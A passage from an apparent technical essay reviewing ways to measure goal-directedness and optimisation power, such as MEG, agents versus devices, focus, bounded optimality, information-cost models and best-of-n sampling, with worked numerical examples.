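MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 on any other square.

In one experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy but took random actions at frequencies from 0.1 to 0.9. In another, it followed optimal policies for goals of one to four squares along the top row and the last column. In both, MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for the true reward and for an unknown utility function, which they searched for with a small neural network.

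| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Randomness 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Randomness 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Randomness 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, goal length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Both scores fell towards zero as the policy became more random, and the score for the true reward fell very steeply. If the one-square goal is the one used in the first experiment, a randomness of 0.1 removes over nine tenths of the score. This is probably because stray moves beside the cliff lose so much reward that a much weaker noisy maximiser would do as well overall.

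The slightly random policy also scored about eleven times as high for the best utility function the network found as for its intended reward. A wrong goal can therefore fit an imperfect agent much better than the right goal does, and this also applies to the limited agent.

MacDermott and colleagues report that in the second experiment, MEG for the true reward decreased as the goal became easier, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. Their figures show this decrease up to a length of three, but the score rises again at four. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

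At length 1, the unknown function scored less than the true reward, although a maximum over all goals can't be lower than the score for one of them. The neural network search guarantees only a lower bound on that maximum, and 34.3 is an average over several runs that varied by about 2.6.

Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough. In large environments, it may take too much computation. Two nearly identical policies can also have very different MEG scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places.

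### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one example, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. MEG scores this mouse zero, but they object that no mouse could score higher in that maze. This objection is weak if we treat MEG as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

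Their more serious point is about how precisely a goal is specified. A mouse that walks to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in less than a certain time. In many situations these goals predict the same behaviour, so a measure based on prediction can't distinguish between them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If the first mouse walks away, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which means reasoning about what the first mouse expects. The calculations soon become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only describes the fit between a formal model and the system it represents. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, warning that MEG depends heavily on which variables an observer chooses. This dependence is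 less of a problem when comparing two agents, provided that we specify one precise goal and use the same model for both.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a planet's orbit is also far from random and can be predicted without a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares a goal with a mechanical rule. It defines a device as a system described by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent as a system described by the function it optimises. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is simpler to describe as an agent that tries to win than as a device, which would take a huge list of numbers.

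They begin with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, and then apply Bayes' rule. If $M_g$ is the average probability that all the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

To test this, they moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. Described as an agent, it wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took one of the best moves towards it. The table shows how surprising several paths were under each description, in nats, with a lower number meaning a better fit.

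| Path | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout route to the blue balloon shows that this method can recognise a goal in an inefficient agent. But the probability that something is an agent doesn't measure its optimisation power. The odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the roundabout route and only about 940 to 1 for the direct route to the magenta balloon, because the longer path gives the observer more evidence.

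In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Modelling the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal explained this path much worse than modelling it as a device, with a surprise of 92.1 nats against 64.5. The surprise fell to 30.3 nats when the model allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally. An agent that seems incompetent may therefore be a competent one whose goal has changed.

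Orseau and colleagues also use a different model of mistakes, in which the agent takes a best action with a fixed probability and otherwise picks any of the other actions with equal probability, however bad they are. In the example with eight outcomes, the version of this model that best fits the limited agent never picks X7. It gives X5 a probability of 1/7, an improvement of 0.19 bits over a uniform guess. The improvement is the same for an agent that always picks X0. The noisy maximiser is better here because it treats X5 as a smaller mistake than X0.

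*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It measures how often language models navigating a grid take an optimal move, and how far their choices diverge from the optimal policy. The divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of 1 bit. Larger grids and more obstacles reduced accuracy and increased the divergence. For a single choice among the eight outcomes, the erratic agent's divergence from the strong one is 0.31 bits, the random agent's is 0.72 and the limited agent's is 1. The limited agent scores worse than the random agent because it never does exactly what the strong agent does.

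*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) presents a later framework for jointly attributing beliefs and desires to a system. The framework is still based on optimal behaviour, but it can represent some agents with limited cognitive abilities.

### Trying hard and doing well

AlphaGo consistently loses to its successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to say it isn't trying to win. Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, uses this example to argue that a measure of goal-directedness shouldn't depend too much on competence. His alternative, focus, is based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. We reward the program for reaching the goal and collect every policy it might have at any stage of training. An agent has high focus if its policy is close to one of these, for instance if the two choose different actions in only a few states.

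If we extend focus to goals with graded utilities, the limited agent could be as focused as the strong one. A learner that had tried only X0 to X5 would settle on X5, so the policy of always picking X5 belongs in the collection. Focus is meant to measure how much an agent is trying, so two agents can be equally focused even if one achieves far more.

The hard part is deciding how much training a policy needs before it enters the collection. With no minimum, every policy qualifies, because training could start from that policy and stop immediately. Shimi tentatively required that the program update its estimate for every state at least once. A commenter replied that a Go program that had visited every state would already be extremely capable, so this minimum would make competence a requirement again.

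Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, made a related objection. He regards generalising to new situations as a key feature of goal-directedness, but the simple learning algorithm that Shimi suggested treats every state separately. If the algorithm has to visit every state first, realistic agents score lower on focus for not knowing things they had no chance to learn. Someone who wants to eat sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. The fully trained policies would already avoid the fruit, so the person would seem less focused on sweetness. Shimi agreed that the example showed a problem with his condition, although he thought the person could still have high focus if such mistakes were rare.

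Very easy goals are another problem, because every policy is perfectly focused on the goal of being in some state or other. One commenter didn't want to say that an agent fetching bananas is fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess". Shimi responded by weighting each goal in inverse proportion to its size, so that a goal with twice as many states counts half as much.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate trying from competence in a more practical way. Everitt is also an author of the MEG paper and Shah is an author of this one. They criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for equating goal-directedness with performance. This is correct for a known goal, where MEG depends only on expected utility. Their measure is the share of the possible gain, with one change:

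$$\frac{E_\pi[u]-E_p[u]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}E_{\pi'}[u]-E_p[u]}$$

The maximum runs only over $\Pi_c$, the policies within the agent's capabilities. If the limited agent can't do better than X5, it scores 1, the same as the strong agent. If it could have reached X7, it scores 0.43.

To estimate capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested language models on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat. They recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size and compared them with the towers it actually built.

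Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most didn't fully use their capabilities. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The results are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method, because the models are now old and the study excluded reasoning models for often inventing the environment's replies. The method assumes that a model does its best when tested on each part of the task separately. If the model is careless there too, the method will underestimate its capabilities and therefore overestimate how goal-directed it is.

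### Mistakes that repeat

The noisy maximiser's main weakness is that it treats mistakes as random. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A on each of the last four days. A noisy maximiser model of someone who wants a short walk still predicts route B for the fifth day, because earlier choices don't affect its prediction once the person's goal and position are known. Laidlaw and Dragan found that in some environments this model predicted people's behaviour no better than a random baseline.

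They solve this by applying the noise to whole policies instead of single choices. In their model, a person adopts policy $\pi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta J(\pi)}$, where $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward, and then keeps to it. Seeing the person take route A four times makes policies that take route A much more likely. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together, this model predicted human players far better than the ordinary noisy maximiser. It did about as well as a model trained to imitate people, while using much less data. The policy-level model still assumes that people are close to optimal.

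*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes a smaller change by letting the strength parameter vary with the situation, which would suit a chess player who is good at openings and poor at endgames. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of imperfect choice are as plausible as the noisy maximiser. For example, an agent might misjudge each option's utility by a random amount and then pick whichever looks best. The paper calls for richer models of bounded rationality, because without them we can't accurately infer what people value from what they do.

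Suppose the limited agent chooses 100 times and picks X5 every time. A noisy maximiser gives X5 the same 16% probability on the hundredth choice as on the first, so it beats uniform guessing by 32 bits out of a possible 300. If we instead apply Laidlaw and Dragan's idea to eight fixed habits, one for each outcome, the observer knows after the first choice that the agent's habit is X5. The observer then predicts the rest perfectly and beats uniform guessing by about 297 bits.

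But almost none of this improvement comes from the goal. An observer who knows that the agent has a fixed habit, but considers all eight habits equally likely, also gets 297 bits. Knowing the utility function adds only 0.32 bits, on the first choice. Better prediction doesn't always mean more optimisation, so we have to subtract what the observer could have predicted without knowing the goal.

Knowing an agent's goal becomes more useful for predicting its choices when the situation changes. Suppose the limited agent always picks X5 because it never examines the last two options. If we rearranged the utilities, a habit of picking X5 would no longer predict its choice, and the noisy-maximiser model would again spread probability over all eight options. We could predict the choice exactly by modelling the agent as a perfect maximiser over the first six options, but we would have to know which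 options it can examine.

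## Measuring an agent by the best its resources allow

If the limited agent never examines the last two options, X5 is the best outcome it can find. We might hold the omission against it, because X7 was available, or excuse it, because it chose the best option it examined. To decide between these views, we need to know not only the results but also how much computation the agent used or had available.

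### Power and effort

Exhaustive search, which checks every option and takes the best, has been the standard test case. With unlimited time it gets the highest possible rarity score, so Tim Tyler insisted in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* that somebody has to specify a deadline.

A lot depends on that deadline. Suppose there are $2^{60}$ equally likely outcomes, and a machine checks a million of them per second in random order. The best outcome it finds in ten minutes scores about 30 bits on average, and the best it finds in ten years scores about 49. It needs about 36,500 years to be certain of scoring the full 60 bits. A clever algorithm that finds the best outcome within a minute scores 60 bits under all three deadlines, so its lead over exhaustive search falls from about 30 bits at ten minutes to 11 at ten years and zero at 36,500 years.

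Armstrong's reply, that time limits already lower the score by making the outcome worse, therefore works once we fix the deadline and the hardware. Tyler still complained that the score describes performance on one problem, whereas "optimisation power" suggests a general ability. That objection matters less when two agents share a goal and face the same problem. But we still can't tell from the score whether an agent did well because it had a good method or a lot of time.

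In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the philosopher Toby Ord asked about two tasks that each require outputting ten million bits. In the first, neighbouring bits must match, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones. In the second, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file.

Only two of the $2^{10,000,000}$ possible strings solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are nice songs, so a song scores less. But a few lines of code can print ten million zeros, and composing a song takes much more work. Ord also asked about a large travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If only two ten-million-bit strings encode an acceptable route, finding one scores the same as printing zeros.

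Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we think of the short program immediately and don't notice the work of inventing it. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle with every bit, yet might find it very easy to sing MP3 files. The first task is harder for someone who submits random strings to a tester that answers only yes or no. He concluded that rarity is the more basic quantity, and that we should build the human sense of what is impressive from it.

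Another commenter objected that the yes-or-no tester changes the problem. With a tester that gives graded feedback, the first task would again be much easier than the song. For example, if the tester reported how many neighbouring pairs differ, a program could fix the pairs one by one from left to right. This would take about ten million tests, compared with an average of $2^{9,999,999}$ for random guessing.

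Ord's tasks show that rarity doesn't measure effort. But the effort a task takes has no single value, because it depends on the search method and the feedback available. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a smooth slope. Natural selection climbs it in small steps, while a human might see how steeply it rises and leap ahead. Yudkowsky prefers to ask how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. Kosoy's measure does something close to this by comparing an agent with other programs.

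### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, meaning achieving goals in many kinds of situation without using many resources. He first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposes a similar correction to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. His pragmatic general intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals, given one probability distribution over goals and another over environments. The efficient version normalises this measure by the computational resources the agent uses.

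Both definitions are about general ability, but we can apply the idea to agents with a single goal. Suppose examining one of the eight options takes one unit of computation. The strong agent examines all eight and the limited agent examines the first six. We add a hasty agent, which examines two options at random and takes the better one. Its expected utility is 5, the same as the limited agent's. The random agent takes the first option it draws.

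| Agent | Options examined | Gain in expected utility | Gain per option | Average rarity in bits | Bits per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Limited | 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| Hasty | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The hasty agent has the highest gain per option, although the strong agent's total gain is more than twice as large. The random agent has the most bits per option, and its score would be infinite if we decided that taking an option without comparing it with anything uses no computation. Dividing by the number of options examined favours agents that examine few, because the first few options bring the largest improvements.

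The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources makes little sense. Yudkowsky conceded that the method is "handwaving" and gave an example in which one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion arithmetical operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. A comparison with random search supports this, because doubling the number of random tries adds only about one bit. If the first mind searched that way, it would reach only about 41 bits with twice the computation.

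Hanson preferred a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. In the example, the strong and hasty agents have the same production function. Both examine some number of options at random and take the best, differing only in how many they examine. With six options, this procedure achieves an average utility of 6.71. The limited agent also examines six but achieves only 5. A single ratio would not show that its problem is its choice of options rather than a lack of computation.

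Yudkowsky replied that the slope of a production function is itself a ratio of extra output to extra input. He still wanted to account for resources, because otherwise natural selection would seem as intelligent as human engineers. He thought engineers given the same 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. But he noticed that this comparison only ranks optimisers with equal resources and doesn't give either of them a score, and he suggested that a partial ordering might be the best we can get.

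Such an ordering would rank one agent above another if the first does at least as well, uses no more of any resource, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. The hasty agent then ranks above the limited one, because it achieves the same expected utility with fewer options. The strong and hasty agents can't be ranked against each other, because the strong agent achieves more but also uses more resources.

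We could rank the strong and hasty agents by subtracting a fixed amount of utility for each option they examine. The strong agent ranks higher if that amount is below a third of a unit, and the hasty agent ranks higher if it is above. Real agents also use memory, energy and time, so we would need an amount to subtract for each. Yudkowsky objects that using market prices for this only passes the problem to whoever sets them. We can't rely on an agent's own trade-offs either. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processor time, memory may be twice as valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

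Commenters on the same post raised two further difficulties. One pointed out that a mind that does well with a trillion operations might not be able to use two trillion, so we would need to know how each mind performs with the other's resources, and perhaps to score how well it scales. Another argued that something is a resource only if using it for one goal prevents us from using it for another. An agent's ultimate goal already accounts for every such trade-off, so on this view it makes no sense to ask how efficiently the agent pursues that goal. This argument is sound for the agent itself, but someone comparing two designs for a chess program still has good reason to ask which would do better on the same computer.

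### The best program for a machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) answers this question without using a ratio. It separates an agent into a machine $M$ and a program $l$ running on it. The value $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running the program on that machine, averaged over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so slow thinking lowers the value by making the outcome worse, as Armstrong suggested.

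A perfectly rational agent follows the best possible rule for turning observations into actions, whether or not any machine could carry it out in time:

$$f_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{f}V(f,\mathbf{E})$$

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best of the programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ that its machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Their example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess. It could hold any one of $2^{67,108,864}$ different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results against the opposition. That program won't always play the best move, because a program that searched to the end of the game to find it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and would lose on time.

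Russell and Subramanian object to requiring an agent to choose the best sequence of calculations for each move, because working out which calculations are best can be harder than the original problem. This is similar to the regress that Ortega and colleagues describe. Bounded optimality avoids it by requiring only that the agent's program be the best its resources allow. The program doesn't have to find or even recognise the best program, and a designer, a learning process or luck could have produced it.

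An example from their paper shows how the best program can differ from the one that computes the best action. An agent has three rules for choosing an action. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and its choice scores 0.2 on average, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds. The agent then acts on the best recommendation it has, and scores 0 if no rule has finished.

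The slow rule recommends the best action but meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.21. The medium rule meets the deadline 50% of the time and earns 0.25, and no sequence of rules does better. On a machine twice as fast, the slow rule needs only 3.5 seconds and earns 0.455, the most any program can earn on that machine.

| Machine | Program | Expected reward | Best possible on that machine | Share of the best |
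|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Slow rule | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary | Medium rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fast | Medium rule | 0.375 | 0.455 | 0.82 |
| Fast | Slow rule | 0.455 | 0.455 | 1 |

The second and fourth agents are both the best possible for their machines, although one earns nearly twice as much as the other. The first agent gets a higher grade than the third while earning little more than half as much. Bounded optimality therefore measures how well an agent is designed, and is a poor guide to its effect on the world. It is useful for choosing between two programs for the same computer, but expected reward is the better measure for someone worried about what an agent might do.

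Good design can still make a practical difference. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks. Slower networks are more accurate, but the next letter arrives at an unpredictable time. At the best rate of arrival, a well-chosen sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

The grade depends on where we draw the line between machine and program. A device that can run only one program is always bounded-optimal, because it has no better program to run. The limited agent's choice of X5 might be excusable if its machine can't examine more than six options, but if the machine could have run a full search, the fault is in the program.

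The best score a machine allows also depends on the set of environments. If each option always has the same utility, a program that picks X7 without examining anything is better than the limited agent's, even on a very slow machine. If the utilities are shuffled randomly each time, an agent that can examine only six options does as well with the first six as with any others. The limited agent would then average 6.71, the best its machine allows.

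Everitt and colleagues face the same problem when they divide a language model's gain by the best that its capabilities allow. They estimate those capabilities by experiment, whereas bounded optimality defines the limit by the machine the agent runs on. Both methods are hard to apply to a complicated agent. Russell and Subramanian say they can't identify the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer, so nobody can say how close a real program comes to it.

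### Ignoring constant factors

Exact bounded optimality may be too strict for general results, because even a trivial change that saves one instruction could disqualify a program. Computer scientists have the same problem when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do likewise. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n$ above $n_0$,

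$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

Here $V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program may be slower than other programs, but one fixed increase in speed must be enough for it to match all of them, however hard the problems become. A similar definition applies to memory.

Exhaustive search usually fails this test if a good algorithm exists. Each extra bit in the answer doubles the time exhaustive search needs, while the good algorithm may need only slightly longer. A machine a thousand times faster lets exhaustive search handle only about ten more bits in the same time. The definition therefore separates exhaustive search from a good method without setting a fixed time limit.

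Russell and Subramanian also construct a program that does well without knowing its deadline in advance. It runs, in turn, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, until it receives a signal that time is up. If each of these programs is the best for its own deadline, the sequence running on a machine four times as fast matches any program designed with knowledge of how the deadlines are distributed.

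The factor $k$ could serve as a rough measure of how far one program is behind another. On the fast machine in the three-rule example, the medium rule would need about 2.8 times the speed to earn 0.455. But the medium rule could not earn more than 0.5 at any speed, so no value of $k$ would let it match a program that earns 0.6. The asymptotic definition also doesn't cover problems below complexity $n_0$, which could include every problem the agent will face.

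### Paying for information

Bounded optimality gives one ideal program for each machine. Ortega and Braun instead describe a continuous range of agents with the same utility function. These are noisy maximisers that pay $1/\beta$ of utility for each nat of departure from their prior habits, so the strength $\beta$ represents resources. For the eight outcomes with a uniform default, the model gives these results:

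| Strength | Expected utility | Departure from the default in bits | Expected utility minus information cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.61 | 0.68 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 6.42 | 1.50 | 5.38 |
| 2 | 6.84 | 2.34 | 6.03 |
| Infinite | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The table describes weaker and stronger agents that share a goal by construction. The first unit of strength raises expected utility by 2.92, and the second by only 0.42. Ortega and Braun interpret the last column as the guaranteed payment that the agent would value as much as the chance to make the choice. With no resources, the choice is worth the default average, and with unlimited resources it is worth as much as the best outcome.

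An agent in this model can succeed through good habits as well as strength. Suppose an agent's habits lead it to X7 half the time and to each other outcome one time in fourteen. Its expected utility is 5 even at zero strength, as much as the limited agent achieves. It may have acquired these habits through years of practice, but in this model only departing from them uses resources. In chess, a master who plays a good opening from memory would seem to use none.

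Ortega and Braun connect strength with computation through random search. If an agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest, the number of draws is its resource. They prove that the result of $m$ draws and the choice of a noisy maximiser of strength $m$ become almost identical as $m$ grows. When $m$ is small, the two can differ widely. With the eight outcomes, four random draws include X7 41% of the time, while a noisy maximiser of strength 4 picks it 98% of the time. The two eventually agree because both become nearly certain to pick the best option, so their agreement is weak support for treating strength as a count of computations.

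A more basic objection is that KL divergence measures how much the agent's choice changes but not how long the agent takes to work out the change. Moving from random strings to one of two acceptable strings is a change of 9,999,999 bits in both the constant-string task and the travelling-salesman problem, although the constant-string task takes a few lines of code and the travelling-salesman problem may take an enormous search. Finding one name among a million is a change of 20 bits, whether it takes about a million random draws on average or, if the names are in alphabetical order, only about 20 comparisons.

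The model can also leave out computation entirely. If an agent spends a week checking whether its usual choice is the best and finds that it is, it doesn't depart from its default, so its measured resource use is zero.

Ortega and Braun remark that fixing the state of a gas molecule, a coin, a door or a train can take the same number of bits but very different amounts of work, so each device needs its own conversion rate from bits to work. They leave to future research how their information costs relate to the time and memory that algorithms need. Information cost is therefore a reasonable stand-in for computation if two agents search in the same simple way, but not if one has a better algorithm.

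### Reasoners who cannot compute every consequence

An agent may also be unable to work out what its own knowledge implies. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) give the example of a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the agent should calculate the digit, which is almost certainly infeasible. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6, but the standard theory can't explain why.

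In some problems, perfect rationality is impossible even with unlimited computation. Suppose one option is worth 1/2, and another is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows every logical truth knows which option its program will choose, but whichever it is, the other option is worth more. No agent can choose the better option in this problem, so a perfectly rational agent can't serve as the standard for measuring others on it.

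Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us the best way to use, for instance, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. They ask instead how an agent should learn over an endless sequence of decisions. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $h$ consists of a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ for every step. The set might contain every rule that a program can compute within a certain time.

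A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

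For a set of test steps $M$, the hypothesis's record up to step $T$ is

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

and the coverage condition requires this sum to go to minus infinity over the steps at which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a distant digit of π and a certain payment $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends the payment, with a promised reward of exactly $x_t$. The agent always receives that reward when it follows the recommendation, so it can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit, with a promised reward slightly below 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, this hypothesis's record improves without limit, so the agent's estimates must also be at least 1/2 in the limit.

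Since the agent mustn't overestimate, it has to earn the larger of 1/2 and $x_t$ on average. It can only do this by taking the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. The agent thus learns to treat a fact it can't compute as a fair coin, although it may bet badly at first.

The set of hypotheses plays the same role here as the machine in bounded optimality. Suppose the certain payment is always 0.6, and a fast computer can calculate the digits in time but a slow one can't. An agent limited to hypotheses that run on the slow computer learns to take the payment every time and earns 0.6. If another agent's set includes the program that calculates the digits, it learns to take the digit when it is 1 and the payment when it is 0, and earns an average of 0.8. Both agents meet the standard for their own set of hypotheses, so the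 standard doesn't rank them, even though the second earns more.

The standard also concerns only the limit of an endless sequence, so an agent could choose badly a million times and still meet it. That means we can't use it to score a finite record. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies a related gap in logical induction, an earlier theory by Garrabrant and colleagues about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims with limited computation. Logical induction gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and it sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

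## What best-of-n sampling and chess show about agents that differ only in computation

Suppose two agents have the same goal and search in the same way, but one searches for longer. We could report how well each agent did, how much computation it used, or both. Examples where the goal is clear help us choose among these options. Two such examples are random search, whose behaviour we can calculate exactly, and chess, where people have measured playing strength for decades.

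### Keeping the best of n draws

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ options at random from the default distribution and keeps the best. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studies its use with language models, where a program collects $n$ answers to the same question, scores each with a reward function and returns the highest-scoring one. An agent that keeps the best of ten draws has the same goal, default and method as one that keeps the best of a thousand, and differs from it only in computation.

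For a given option, $t$ is the default probability of doing at least as well as that option. If no two draws tie, one random option in ten falls in the best tenth and one in a hundred in the best hundredth, so for a single draw $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has the smallest $t$, and its rarity is $-\log_2 t$ bits.

We can find the average rarity by thinking about light bulbs. For a single draw, the chance that $-\ln t$ is greater than $w$ is $e^{-w}$. The same formula gives the chance that a bulb lasts longer than $w$ years, if it lasts one year on average and is never more likely to fail because of its age. The best of $n$ draws corresponds to the bulb that lasts longest. With $n$ bulbs burning, the first failure takes $1/n$ years on average, the next takes another $1/(n-1)$, and the last bulb takes one more year after all the others have failed.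 The total is the $n$th harmonic number $H_n$, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits:

$$\text{average rarity}=\frac{H_n}{\ln 2}=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

For the KL divergence, let $u=1-t$ be the share of default outcomes that are worse than the option. The best draw is below $u$ only if all $n$ draws are, which has probability $u^n$. The best draw therefore has density $nu^{n-1}$, whereas a single draw has density 1. The average of $\ln u$ for the best draw is $-1/n$, so the divergence from the default, in nats, is

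$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table gives both measures in bits. It also shows the chance that the agent's choice beats one fresh random draw, and the choice's average utility under two possible distributions. One is a bell curve, with utility measured in standard deviations above the average. The other is a heavy-tailed distribution in which utility exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1.

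| Draws | Average rarity | KL divergence | Chance of beating a fresh draw | Average utility, bell curve | Average utility, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.02 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 5.22 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 56.1 |

Once n is fairly large, doubling the number of draws adds about one bit to each measure. Going from 10 draws to 20, for example, adds 0.96 bits of rarity and 0.93 bits of divergence. Rarity remains about 2.28 bits higher than divergence, so the two measures agree about the difference between two agents that both search a lot.

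The utility gained from extra draws depends on the distribution. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 3.3 bits in every case. On the bell curve it adds 0.73 standard deviations, and with the heavy tail it more than triples the average utility. If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average utility equals the chance of beating a fresh draw, and the extra 900 draws raise it by only 0.009. A difference in bits therefore measures how many times more one agent searched, but not how much better its result was.

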